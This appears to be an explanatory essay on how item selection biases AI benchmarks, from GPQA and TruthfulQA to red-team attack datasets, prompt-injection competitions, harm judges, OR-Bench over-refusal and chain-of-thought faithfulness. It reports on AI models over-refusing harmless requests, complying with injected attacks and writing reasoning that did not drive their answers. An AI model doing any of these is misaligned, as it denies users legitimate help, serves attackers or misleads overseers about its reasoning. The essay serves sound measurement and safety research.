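Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If b is 0 and a is 2, a model with an ability of 1 succeeds 88% of the time and a model with an ability of −1 succeeds 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the item separates the two models less well.

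This formula gives each model a single ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Predictability* describes a version with several:

P = σ(U · V + Z)

U lists the model's abilities, V lists how much each ability matters for the item, and Z sets how easy the item is overall. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

When models differ in more than one ability, an item's estimated difficulty depends on which models supplied the answers. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of knowledge items and reasoning items, and a model with an ability of 1 in the relevant skill has a 50% chance of solving each item. The reference models used to estimate difficulty have a knowledge ability of 1 and a reasoning ability of 0, so they solve 50% of the knowledge items and 27% of the reasoning items. If the builder keeps only the items they solve less than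 40% of the time, only reasoning items remain. A new model with the opposite strengths ties with the reference models at 38% on the full pool but beats them by 50% to 27% on the kept set. Unrelated models with the same strengths as the reference models would be at the same disadvantage.

Selecting items for high discrimination can also remove a skill from the test. If the reference models vary widely in knowledge but have similar reasoning ability, an analysis that assumes a single ability will mostly measure knowledge. Reasoning items will seem to discriminate poorly, since models with high and low estimated ability do about equally well on them. If the test builder drops those items, the test will not be able to separate later models that differ mainly in reasoning.

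Reweighting the difficulty levels has limits as a way to recover scores on the original pool. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues measure difficulty by how often earlier models fail, and a knowledge question and a reasoning question can have the same failure rate. If the dataset builder kept mostly one type, reweighting the levels will not restore the original mix.

### Questions that favor one model family

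Real models differ in this way. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two versions of Llama-3-70B, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. They scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy did better on questions about adjective order, and Smaug on logical deductions about three objects.

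When two models have nearly equal totals, a model that is ahead on some tasks has to be behind on others, however those skills are related among models in general. Choosing such a pair is like choosing questions from a narrow band of difficulty. The pair therefore doesn't show that being good at one task makes a model worse at another.

The same problem affects tests for differential item functioning (DIF), a term from human testing. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that an item shows DIF if its difficulty or another estimated property differs between test-takers of the same ability from different groups, such as men and women. For language models, the groups can be model families.

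Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared descendants of Llama and Qwen in *Differential item functioning as an item-level diagnostic for LLM benchmarks*. According to *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, they tested six benchmarks, and in all but one of them over a third of the questions showed large DIF. They also identified two question features that predicted which family would do better. Sorting new questions by those features turned a near-tie into a lead of 6 to 11 points for either family, on both BBH and MuSR, another reasoning benchmark. A builder who selects for difficulty could similarly favor one family by accident if the hard questions share such a feature.

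Lee and colleagues matched models on total score, so some of this DIF may reflect families with different mixes of abilities. Zheng and Yang tried to separate this effect from other family differences. They first fitted a statistical model with several abilities and no information about families, then looked for family differences that remained. The number of dimensions that best balanced prediction and simplicity was 8 for WinoGrande and 128 for BBH and MMLU. One ability is clearly too few, although these dimensions are aids to prediction rather than identifiable skills.

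Family differences remained after this adjustment and were similar in two separate groups of developers, but they don't account for every change in ranking. On the four benchmarks where selecting items with little DIF reversed many close rankings, pairs from the same family reversed about 10 percentage points more often than under random selection. For pairs from different families, the increase was 7 to 18 points larger. Difficulty selection does not always have such effects, since Li established no reversals on BigCodeBench-Hard.

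### Larger models and TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) reported in *TruthfulQA* that larger language models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, even though larger models did better on most language tasks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror, and a model that imitates human text well may repeat the superstition about seven years of bad luck.

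The researchers tested their first questions on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and discarded those it answered correctly on repeated attempts. This left 437 filtered questions. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The table gives the average truth score, from 0 to 1, for each size of GPT-3. The scores on the filtered questions can be calculated from the other two columns.

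| GPT-3 parameters | All questions | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 175 billion | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The filter exaggerated the decline but did not create all of it. From the smallest model to the largest, the score fell by 0.12 on all questions and by 0.09 on the unfiltered ones. In the last step, from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, the score fell on the filtered questions, which the largest model had helped select, but rose slightly on the unfiltered ones. With only 380 unfiltered questions, that rise could easily be chance, so the unfiltered results show no clear change at the largest sizes.

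Results from other models suggest that the decline was partly real. Lin and colleagues did not use GPT-Neo/J to filter the questions, but its score on the unfiltered ones still fell from 0.38 for the smallest version to 0.29 for the largest. GPT-2 and UnifiedQA also declined, though by less. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. The decline therefore seems to come from the misconceptions rather than the form of the questions.

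Part of it also comes from how TruthfulQA defines truthfulness. It counts "No comment" as true, and small models gave more uninformative answers. From the smallest GPT-3 to the largest, the share of informative answers rose from 73% to 98%, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 14% to 18%.

The unfiltered questions were also partly selected for difficulty, because Lin and colleagues wrote them after learning what fooled GPT-3 and expected models to get them wrong. Even without a filter, the result would apply only to questions about misconceptions, not to factual questions in general. The discarded questions would be the best check on the filter because they came from the same pool as the ones that were kept.

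The trend is now mainly of historical interest. In an appendix on newer systems, the researchers reported that performance had started to improve with size again for the largest models from Anthropic, the Gopher project and OpenAI's InstructGPT series. Anthropic's model showed this improvement only after it was trained to act as if it had been given a prompt for helpful, honest behavior.

### Regression to the mean in a rebuilt ImageNet test

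Builders also use noisy measurements to choose items, which can produce a false trend even when there is no trade-off between demands. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues studied a large example in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on the original ImageNet test, even though the makers of ImageNet-v2 had matched its images to the originals on how often annotators accepted their labels.

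As an analogy, suppose every coin in pile A always lands heads and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and picks the coins from pile B that match those from pile A. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times and be picked. On the next ten flips, the chosen fair coins will average only five heads.

The candidate photographs for ImageNet-v2 came from Flickr, and many had doubtful labels. ImageNet's builders had already removed most such images from the original set. If a Flickr image and an ImageNet image got the same score from about ten annotators, the Flickr image's score was more likely to be too high by chance.

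In a simple model, Engstrom and colleagues describe the true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool by a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β, and those in ImageNet by the same curve with α raised by 1. After matching with n annotators per image, a share n / (n + α + β) of the new set follows the ImageNet distribution, and the rest still follows the Flickr distribution. If α and β are both 2, 29% of the new set still follows the Flickr distribution with ten annotators, and 9% does with 40.

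The researchers then had 40 new annotators judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the earlier measurements, the frequency had been slightly higher for the new images, at 73% against 71%.

The average accuracy drop for the classifiers they studied was 11.7 points. Reweighting the new images by the fresh measurements reduced it to 5.7 points. Measurements from 40 annotators still contain some noise, and two methods of correcting for it reduced the drop further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points. The 3.6-point estimate has a margin of error of 1.5 points. If it is right, noisy matching accounted for about 8 of the original 11.7 points.

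ImageNet-v2's matching made the new test harder than intended, but selecting questions that the filter models got wrong raises later scores. New models will do better on the questions that the filter models missed through bad luck, and this improvement can look like progress.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and BIG-Bench Hard

A new method can score higher than the one used to select the test because of luck or real differences in their strengths. Suppose an old prompt and a new prompt each let a model solve 600 of 1,000 questions, and success with one is unrelated to success with the other. A researcher keeps only the 400 questions that the old prompt failed. The new prompt solves 240 of them, or 60%, while the old prompt's recorded score is zero. This comparison leaves out the 240 questions that only the old prompt solved.

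Running the old prompt again would remove the part of this gap due to luck. But if each prompt reliably solved different questions, the old prompt would still score zero, and we would have to include the discarded questions to see that the two were equally good.

BBH is a milder case, because its builders selected whole tasks. They started with BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores or an unsuitable scoring method. They also removed tasks on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models had already beaten the average human rater on 65% of BIG-Bench tasks.

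The BBH paper reports that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, raised scores on the benchmark considerably. Each BBH task has at least 103 examples, so luck affects its score much less than it affects a single question. Researchers can also run prompts with and without chain-of-thought afresh on the same tasks, which prevents luck in the original scores from favoring either one. The gain on BBH can then be real but still larger than the gain on an ordinary set of tasks.

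*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) gave reason to expect this. It suggests that the method helps most when a task is hard and needs several steps, the model is large, and making models larger has brought little improvement on the task. A rule that removes solved tasks will tend to keep tasks like these.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) supports this with a broader comparison, combining results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with math and logic, and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, accuracy was almost the same with and without it unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. BBH contains both algorithmic tasks and more traditional language tasks, so its average gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends partly on how many of each were selected.

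The selection rule also affects comparisons between models and people. A task could stay in BBH because models did badly on it or because its human raters did unusually well. The recorded human average on the kept tasks is therefore probably somewhat too high, and some of the gap between people and models would close if new people took the same tests.

Researchers continued to use the selected tasks. *Chain of Code* (2023) tests a method in which a language model writes code and simulates the parts that a computer cannot run. The paper uses BBH to make sure it covers the most challenging tasks. Its models were newer than those that had determined the selection, so luck in the old scores mattered less, but the tasks were still ones on which earlier models had trailed people.

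Whether to prompt for a chain of thought now matters much less. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in steps before it answers. BBH also became too easy. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% on it. Kazemi and colleagues noted that most of its problems take only a few steps, because they were designed to challenge the models of their time. Some also have shortcuts. In one task about drawing shapes from written commands, the answer is always "triangle" if there are three line commands.

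### Experts and models on GPQA Diamond

Builders can also select questions that people get right. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, in the original human results, experts in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with web access. Guessing would give 25%. GPQA Diamond contains the 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

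This rule raises the expert reviewers' score for the same reason that a failure screen lowers a filter model's score. Suppose experts have a 50% chance of getting each question right in one half of the set and an 80% chance in the other half, for an average of 65%. If a question stays only when two experts both get it right, those two experts score 100% on the kept set. New experts would score about 72%, which is above 65% because the rule keeps more of the easier questions. They would score below 100% because the rule selected for the first two experts' lucky answers, not theirs.

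The published figures for real experts differ in a similar way. OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs to take Diamond, and they scored just under 70%, according to a news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a page about running the test, gives an expert score of 69.7%. It credits the original GPQA paper for this figure, which probably came from OpenAI. LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, lists 81.3% for experts on Diamond. If that is the original reviewers' score, the selection rule must have had exceptions, because otherwise they would have scored 100%.

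The choice of baseline decided whether o1, which scored 77.3% on Diamond, was ahead of human experts.

| Human comparison | Expert score | o1's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on all 448 questions | 65% | 12.3 |
| New experts on Diamond | 69.7% | 7.6 |
| Expert score on Diamond listed by LabIndex | 81.3% | −4.0 |

OpenAI made the most suitable comparison of the three, because its experts answered the same questions as the model and had no part in choosing them. But the comparison applies only to questions that earlier experts could answer and most non-experts could not. Requiring experts to succeed probably removed some faulty questions, which would raise the scores of both models and people. Requiring non-experts to fail removed questions that people could answer with a web search, some of which models might also have found easy, so the two requirements together could have raised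 or lowered a model's score.

The mix of subjects also affects the size of a model's lead. On Diamond, o1 scored 92.8% in physics but 64.7% in chemistry. Its overall lead over GPT-4o was 26.7 points, but would have been 21.8 if biology, chemistry and physics had counted equally.

Because experts had to agree with the answer key, Diamond should contain fewer wrong keys than a set of questions that models failed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) nevertheless flags 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it analyzed. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models tended to choose the same option, which the key marks as wrong. Only a specialist could tell whether the key is mistaken or the stronger models chose a convincing wrong option.

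Models have improved so much that the choice of human baseline no longer affects who is ahead. Anthropic reported 50.4% for Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and judged it somewhat below expert level. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA clearly saturated. The choice of baseline still affects the size of the lead, which ranges from 15 points over the highest expert score to 31 over the lowest. The lowest score, 65%, appears in Artificial Analysis' description of Diamond but comes from the full GPQA set.

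## What a red-team dataset of successful attacks can and cannot show

Safety researchers also collect cases that models get wrong, though usually not to make a test harder. In red teaming, people or automated tools try to make a model produce harmful output. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) adds that the developer then updates the model to avoid such output. An attack succeeds when the model fails, so keeping only the successful attacks is a failure screen.

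Developers need successful attacks to fix the weaknesses they exploit, and competitions pay for them, while failed attempts are numerous and seem uninformative. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Roughly 62,000 succeeded, so there were about 28 failures for every success.

A dataset of only successful attacks can prove that a model is capable of a harmful response. One genuine example is enough, however the tester found it, and the developer can rerun the attack later to check a fix. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this an existence proof and distinguish it from measurement. But to learn how often attacks work, or what makes them work, researchers also need data on the failed attempts.

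### Successes without the attempts

Suppose testers try two styles of attack.

| Style | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 40 | 5% | 57% |
| B | 200 | 30 | 15% | 43% |

Someone who has only the 70 successes will see more of style A and may think it is the more effective one. In fact B works three times as often, and A leads only because testers tried it four times as often. The relation is

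successes of A / successes of B = (attempts with A / attempts with B) × (success rate of A / success rate of B)

or 40/30 = 4 × 1/3. A success-only dataset gives the left side and neither factor on the right. If testers had made 400 attempts in each style, the same 70 successes would mean that A worked more often, at 10% against 7.5%. A random sample of the failures would be enough to compare the styles, as in a medical case-control study.

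If real attackers choose styles in the same proportions as the testers, the 57% means that blocking style A would prevent more of the successful attacks. But testers' choices often depend on prizes, instructions or what the researchers need. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attempts on 12 models, and 17,739 of them targeted a single model because the researchers needed those conversations as training data. Even if all 12 models had been equally easy to attack, attacks on that one would have made up 46% of the successes.

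Researchers must also decide what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 for judging and succeeded with 8,648. The success rate was 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt, so the submissions were selected for looking successful. The 3.2% figure may miss some successes, because nobody judged the unsubmitted attempts.

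### Traits that look like substitutes

Success is a collider when several traits of a prompt contribute to it. Two traits that each help an attack can look like substitutes among successful attacks, even if testers combined them at random. A researcher might conclude that using both is pointless, even though prompts with both may work best.

The direction of this bias is harder to predict for attacks than for exam questions. When success rates are only a few percent, a second trait can multiply the effect of the first without pushing the success rate to 100%, so the false association could be zero or positive as well as negative. Nobody can tell which without data on the failed attempts.

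The target model is another cause of success. Suppose testers try 1,000 strong prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones on each of two models.

| Target | Ordinary prompts that succeed | Strong prompts that succeed | Strong prompts among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 300 | 500 | 63% |
| Robust model | 10 | 200 | 95% |

A model's weakness is often enough to explain a successful attack, so success against a weak model is less evidence that the prompt was strong. In a dataset that pools successes across models, strong prompts will appear correlated with robust targets, even if testers used them equally often on weak and robust models.

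This selection also affects claims about transfer, where an attack found on one model works on another. Suppose strong prompts work on a third model 40% of the time and ordinary ones 10% of the time. Attacks that succeeded on the robust model will then transfer 39% of the time, and those that succeeded on the weak model 29% of the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same pattern in real attacks and suggests using transfer as a measure of an attack's strength. That is reasonable, but selection alone could produce the pattern, so it doesn't show that testers worked harder on the robust models or that those models share special weaknesses with the others.

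### False alarms from automated judges

Large red-team projects rely on automated judges to classify responses as harmful or harmless. Suppose a judge is run on 10,000 responses and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

| Truly harmful | Correct flags | False alarms | Harmless share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 30% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 160 | 8% |

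This is error enrichment, but the errors are the judge's mistakes instead of wrong answer keys. A safer model has a larger share of false alarms among its recorded failures, even if the judge is equally accurate for every model.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues provide data for a real comparison in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). They collected 1,040 responses that two older Llama models gave to harmful requests while under attack, and one researcher labeled 48 of the responses as harmful. The last column follows from their counts.

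| Judge | Harmful responses flagged, of 48 | Harmless responses flagged, of 992 | Harmless share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 78% |

Llama Guard 3 performed much like the hypothetical judge, catching 94% of harmful responses and wrongly flagging 2% of harmless ones. If only 1% of the responses had been harmful instead of 4.6%, 68% of its flags would have been wrong at the same error rates. These figures depend on one person's view of what is harmful, and Wan and colleagues treat that person's labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

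A judge's errors can also change which topics appear in a dataset of successful attacks. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses, and 14 of those 16 involved misinformation, so a dataset selected by this classifier would contain little misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of the model's harmless responses, of which 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A dataset selected by OpenAI Moderation would count these refusals as successful attacks and make Llama 3 look vulnerable to requests about weapons.

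Such errors can make one model look safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result for a single response per request:

observed success rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of attempts correctly on both. If the judge detects 90% of successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones, the observed success rate is 60%. If it detects 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second, the observed rate is 46%. Wan and colleagues found a real disagreement of this kind. The HarmBench classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%.

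*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team test in which most of the reported successes were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that judges looking for signs of compliance catch about 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flag about 30% of failed ones. At those rates, only 14% of flagged attacks are real successes when 5% of attacks succeed. The 30% figure is rough. The phrase matching that Wan and colleagues tested had a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, but it looked for refusals rather than compliance.

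Repeated attempts make false alarms even more common. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that correcting for judge errors substantially lowers the reported success of several attack methods. It recommends collecting several flagged outputs before counting a success.

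Some dataset builders select prompts by a judge's verdict. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) kept only prompts whose responses Llama Guard classified as harmful. The share of false alarms in such a dataset depends on how often the models actually complied across all the prompts tried, which the kept prompts cannot show.

### Anthropic's 2022 red-team data

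The dataset that Ganguli and colleagues released for Anthropic avoids the main problem because it includes failed attempts. Testers rated the success of their own attempts from 0 to 4 and judged about 35% successful. The researchers assigned testers to models at random, which makes it less likely that the best testers all attacked the same model.

Ganguli and colleagues could compare success rates because their dataset included failed attacks. Among the five most common types of attack, those seeking nonviolent unethical behavior, such as lying or cheating, succeeded relatively often. A list of successes could have shown only that such attacks were common among successes. Anyone who keeps only the highly rated attacks from the dataset will likewise be unable to compare success rates.

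Other kinds of selection remain. About 15% of the testers made 80% of the attempts, so the data mostly reflect the habits of around 50 people. At each turn, the tester saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, so the recorded success rate does not describe an ordinary user, who sees only one reply.

The release also leaves out conversations in which an automated search found possible personal information, such as addresses or identity numbers. This was a sensible privacy measure, but it should remove successful attempts to obtain such information more often than failed ones. The public data would understate how often those attacks worked. This bias is predicted from the selection rule rather than measured.

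Raters often disagreed about what counted as a success. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, four raters reached 0.32 with the full range of ratings and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. A success-only subset will therefore include some conversations because their rater was lenient.

### Benchmarks from public competitions

The two competitions mentioned earlier tested AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Many of the attacks were indirect prompt injections, meaning instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Both competitions produced benchmarks that contain only successful attacks.

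For the 2025 benchmark, the organizers applied a stricter automated judge and then kept up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum was 4,840 attacks, and they kept about 4,700. Nearly every combination reached the limit of five, so the number of attacks per model barely reflects how easy each model was to attack.

Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks per combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. If a weak model had 450 successes in one scenario, each had a 2% chance of entering the benchmark, while all nine would enter if a robust model had only nine. The quota therefore overrepresents attacks that worked on robust models, and these attacks are probably stronger and more likely to transfer. This makes the benchmark a demanding test, but its average transfer rate is likely to be higher than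 that of a typical successful attack. Neither competition measured this difference.

Researchers can rerun each attack on every model, as both teams did. This adds the missing failures for the chosen attacks, but not the attacks that never succeeded on any model. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may inflate apparent transfer.

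Their public release has the opposite bias. For security reasons, it contains only 95 attacks, all of which worked on a Qwen model but failed on all the closed models, whose weights are not public. This selection rule alone would make the closed models look perfectly robust in any comparison with Qwen based on the release, apart from random variation when the attacks are rerun.

Selection can also affect the measured relation between capability and robustness. The 2025 benchmark's tests included new models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, that participants had never attacked. The attacks were chosen because they had worked on older models, which gave the new models an advantage. If the new models are also more capable, capability will appear to improve robustness. Testing each model without the attacks first found on it would reduce this advantage, but older models could still be at a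 disadvantage against attacks found on related models.

The organizers found that more capable models tended to be less vulnerable, but judged the pattern too inconsistent to rely on. Selection may explain part of it, though nobody has measured how much. The success rates in the later competition are better evidence because they include failed attacks and every model was attacked directly. They ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Dziemian and colleagues found that they correlated only weakly with capability. However, most of the models were among the leading systems of their time, and such a narrow range of capability could hide a stronger relation.

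*SoK* (2026) merges twenty public collections of prompt-injection attacks. The benchmarks include only attacks their builders selected, while the competitions include all distinct submissions, labeled for success only where the organizers released that information. A trait that is more common in the benchmark attacks could therefore reflect the builders' preferences rather than what makes an attack work.

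### Harmless prompts that models refuse

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applies a failure screen to the opposite kind of safety error, over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request. A language model rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models checked the rewrites, and the full set consists of 80,000 prompts that passed. The hard subset is a random sample of about 1,000 of the prompts that at least three models on a panel refused.

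| Model | Named as a filter model | Refused in full set | Refused in hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude-3-opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | No | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-70b | Yes | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| Mistral-large | No | 1.4% | 9.7% |

GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 refused almost four times as many prompts as Claude-3-opus in the full set, but far fewer in the hard subset. Cui and colleagues detected refusals with phrase matching in the full set and with GPT-4 in the hard subset, but the two methods agreed closely for both models, so the change of method can't explain the reversal. They warn that the subset amplifies refusal rates and recommend the full set as a guide to normal use.

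The screen may also have collected prompts that models were right to refuse. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the prompts were toxic before checking, 1.8% of those that passed would still be toxic. Llama-3-70b refused 37.7% of the hard prompts but only 2.2% of the full set, so the hard prompts can't be more than about 6% of the full set. If 90% of the remaining toxic prompts qualified as hard, they would make up at least 27% of the hard subset. If half qualified, they would make up at least 15%. These predictions would be lower if fewer than 10% of the original prompts were toxic, as Cui and colleagues believe, though they acknowledge that some toxic or debatable prompts may remain.

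OR-Bench mainly claims that greater safety brings more over-refusal. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also refused more of the hard subset, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Selecting the hard subset exaggerated this relation slightly but did not create it. For the 20 models with published results on every set, the correlation is 0.96 with the hard subset and 0.89 with the full set.

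*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a later audit of 21 open-weight models, nevertheless found almost no relation between over-refusal and harmful compliance on OR-Bench, with a correlation of −0.03. The audit tested different models and used a linear correlation, which a few extreme models can strongly affect. It also counted a response to a toxic prompt as a failure only if the content was unsafe, whereas Cui and colleagues counted any answer as a failure, so both of their measures depended on how readily a model refused. In the audit, Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.80% of harmless prompts and giving unsafe responses to 0.16% of toxic ones.

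## Judging model reasoning only on correct answers

Most of the datasets described so far keep what models get wrong, but some researchers who study model reasoning keep only the correct answers. They want to know whether a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. A model can write a convincing argument that played no part in producing its answer, which would mislead anyone who reads the argument to decide whether to trust the answer.

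One common check is an intervention test, in which a researcher edits a reasoning step and sees whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a model writes that 3 boxes of 4 pens hold 12 pens, and 5 loose pens bring the total to 17. If the researcher changes the 12 to 14, a model that relies on its written steps should answer 19. If it still answers 17, it probably reached that answer some other way. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added mistakes to models' written reasoning or paraphrased it. The models relied heavily on that reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

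The test is harder to interpret when the original answer was already wrong, which is one reason to discard wrong answers. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) discarded them to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task. They call this standard practice and cite Lanham and colleagues as a precedent. But in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) checked 18 papers and did not find that filter in Lanham and colleagues' tests. They also worked out how much the filter can change a faithfulness score and measured the change in several models.

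### Shortcuts and difficulty

A model can be right because it used its written reasoning or because it had a shortcut, such as a remembered answer, so correctness is a collider. Suppose a model relies on its reasoning for half of all problems and, independently, has a shortcut for half. Either one gives the right answer, so the model gets 75% of the problems right. Among the correct answers, it relied on its reasoning every time it had no shortcut, but only half the time it had one. A researcher could wrongly conclude that having a shortcut makes the model ignore its reasoning.

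That false association is collider bias in the strict sense. The filter also raises the share of problems on which the model relied on its reasoning, from half to two-thirds, but this happens because reasoning helps the model get answers right. Without any shortcuts, every correct answer would come from the reasoning, so the share would rise to 100%.

Differences in difficulty can also raise the score. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. The model answers 90% of the easy problems correctly and passes the intervention test on 80% of them. It answers 30% of the hard problems correctly and passes the test on 40% of them. Even if answering correctly and passing the test are unrelated within each group, the model passes the test on 70% of the problems it got right, compared with 60% of all problems, because most of its correct answers are to easy problems.

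### A formula for the gap

Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after the edit and 0 if it does not. The faithfulness score on all problems is the average of A, written E[A]. The score on correct answers is E[AC] / P(C=1), the share of problems that pass both tests divided by the model's accuracy. Pan and Pan subtract one from the other:

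Δ = E[AC] / P(C=1) − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A] × P(C=1)) / P(C=1) = Cov(A, C) / P(C=1)

This is pure algebra, so it holds whatever causes the relation between A and C. The filter raises the score if correct answers pass the intervention test more often than wrong ones, and lowers it if they pass less often. The same gap can be written as

Δ = share of wrong answers × (score on correct answers − score on wrong answers)

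A model that is nearly always right must therefore have a small gap. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, a Gemma model became more confident in the right answer when they corrupted its reasoning. The model was 99% accurate on that task, so discarding its wrong answers can hardly explain the result.

### Arithmetic problems with known answers

To measure the gap, researchers need to know how the answer should change even when the model got the original problem wrong. Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier results. They changed one intermediate value and used a program to calculate the new correct answer. Each model solved the original and edited problems separately, and passed the intervention test if it got the edited one right.

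This differs from the pen example because Pan and Pan edited the problem rather than the model's own reasoning. A model can fail their test by making an arithmetic mistake, even if its answer depends entirely on the reasoning it wrote. Their test is close to a second accuracy test on a related problem, so we should expect some correlation with accuracy on the original problem.

They tested four models from ZhipuAI and DeepSeek that made errors on the original problems. The scores on wrong answers can be calculated from the counts they published.

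| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Score, all answers | Score, correct answers | Score, wrong answers | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 50.7% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 42.9% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 47.1% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

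GLM-5.3 got both versions right on 299 of its 1,000 problems. Its covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or 0.0379, and dividing that by its accuracy of 0.515 gives the gap of 7.4 points. GLM-5.2 has a much smaller gap partly because only 21% of its answers were wrong, so the filter removed few of them.

All four gaps are positive, but two of the intervals include zero. Across the four models, the odds of passing the intervention test were 1.70 times as high when the original answer was correct. The association remains without GLM-5.3, which supplied most of the data, but the evidence is much weaker (p = 0.025). Pan and Pan counted missing or unreadable answers as failures. If those answers are excluded, GLM-5.3's gap falls only to 7.1 points, but GLM-5.2's falls from 1.6 to 0.9.

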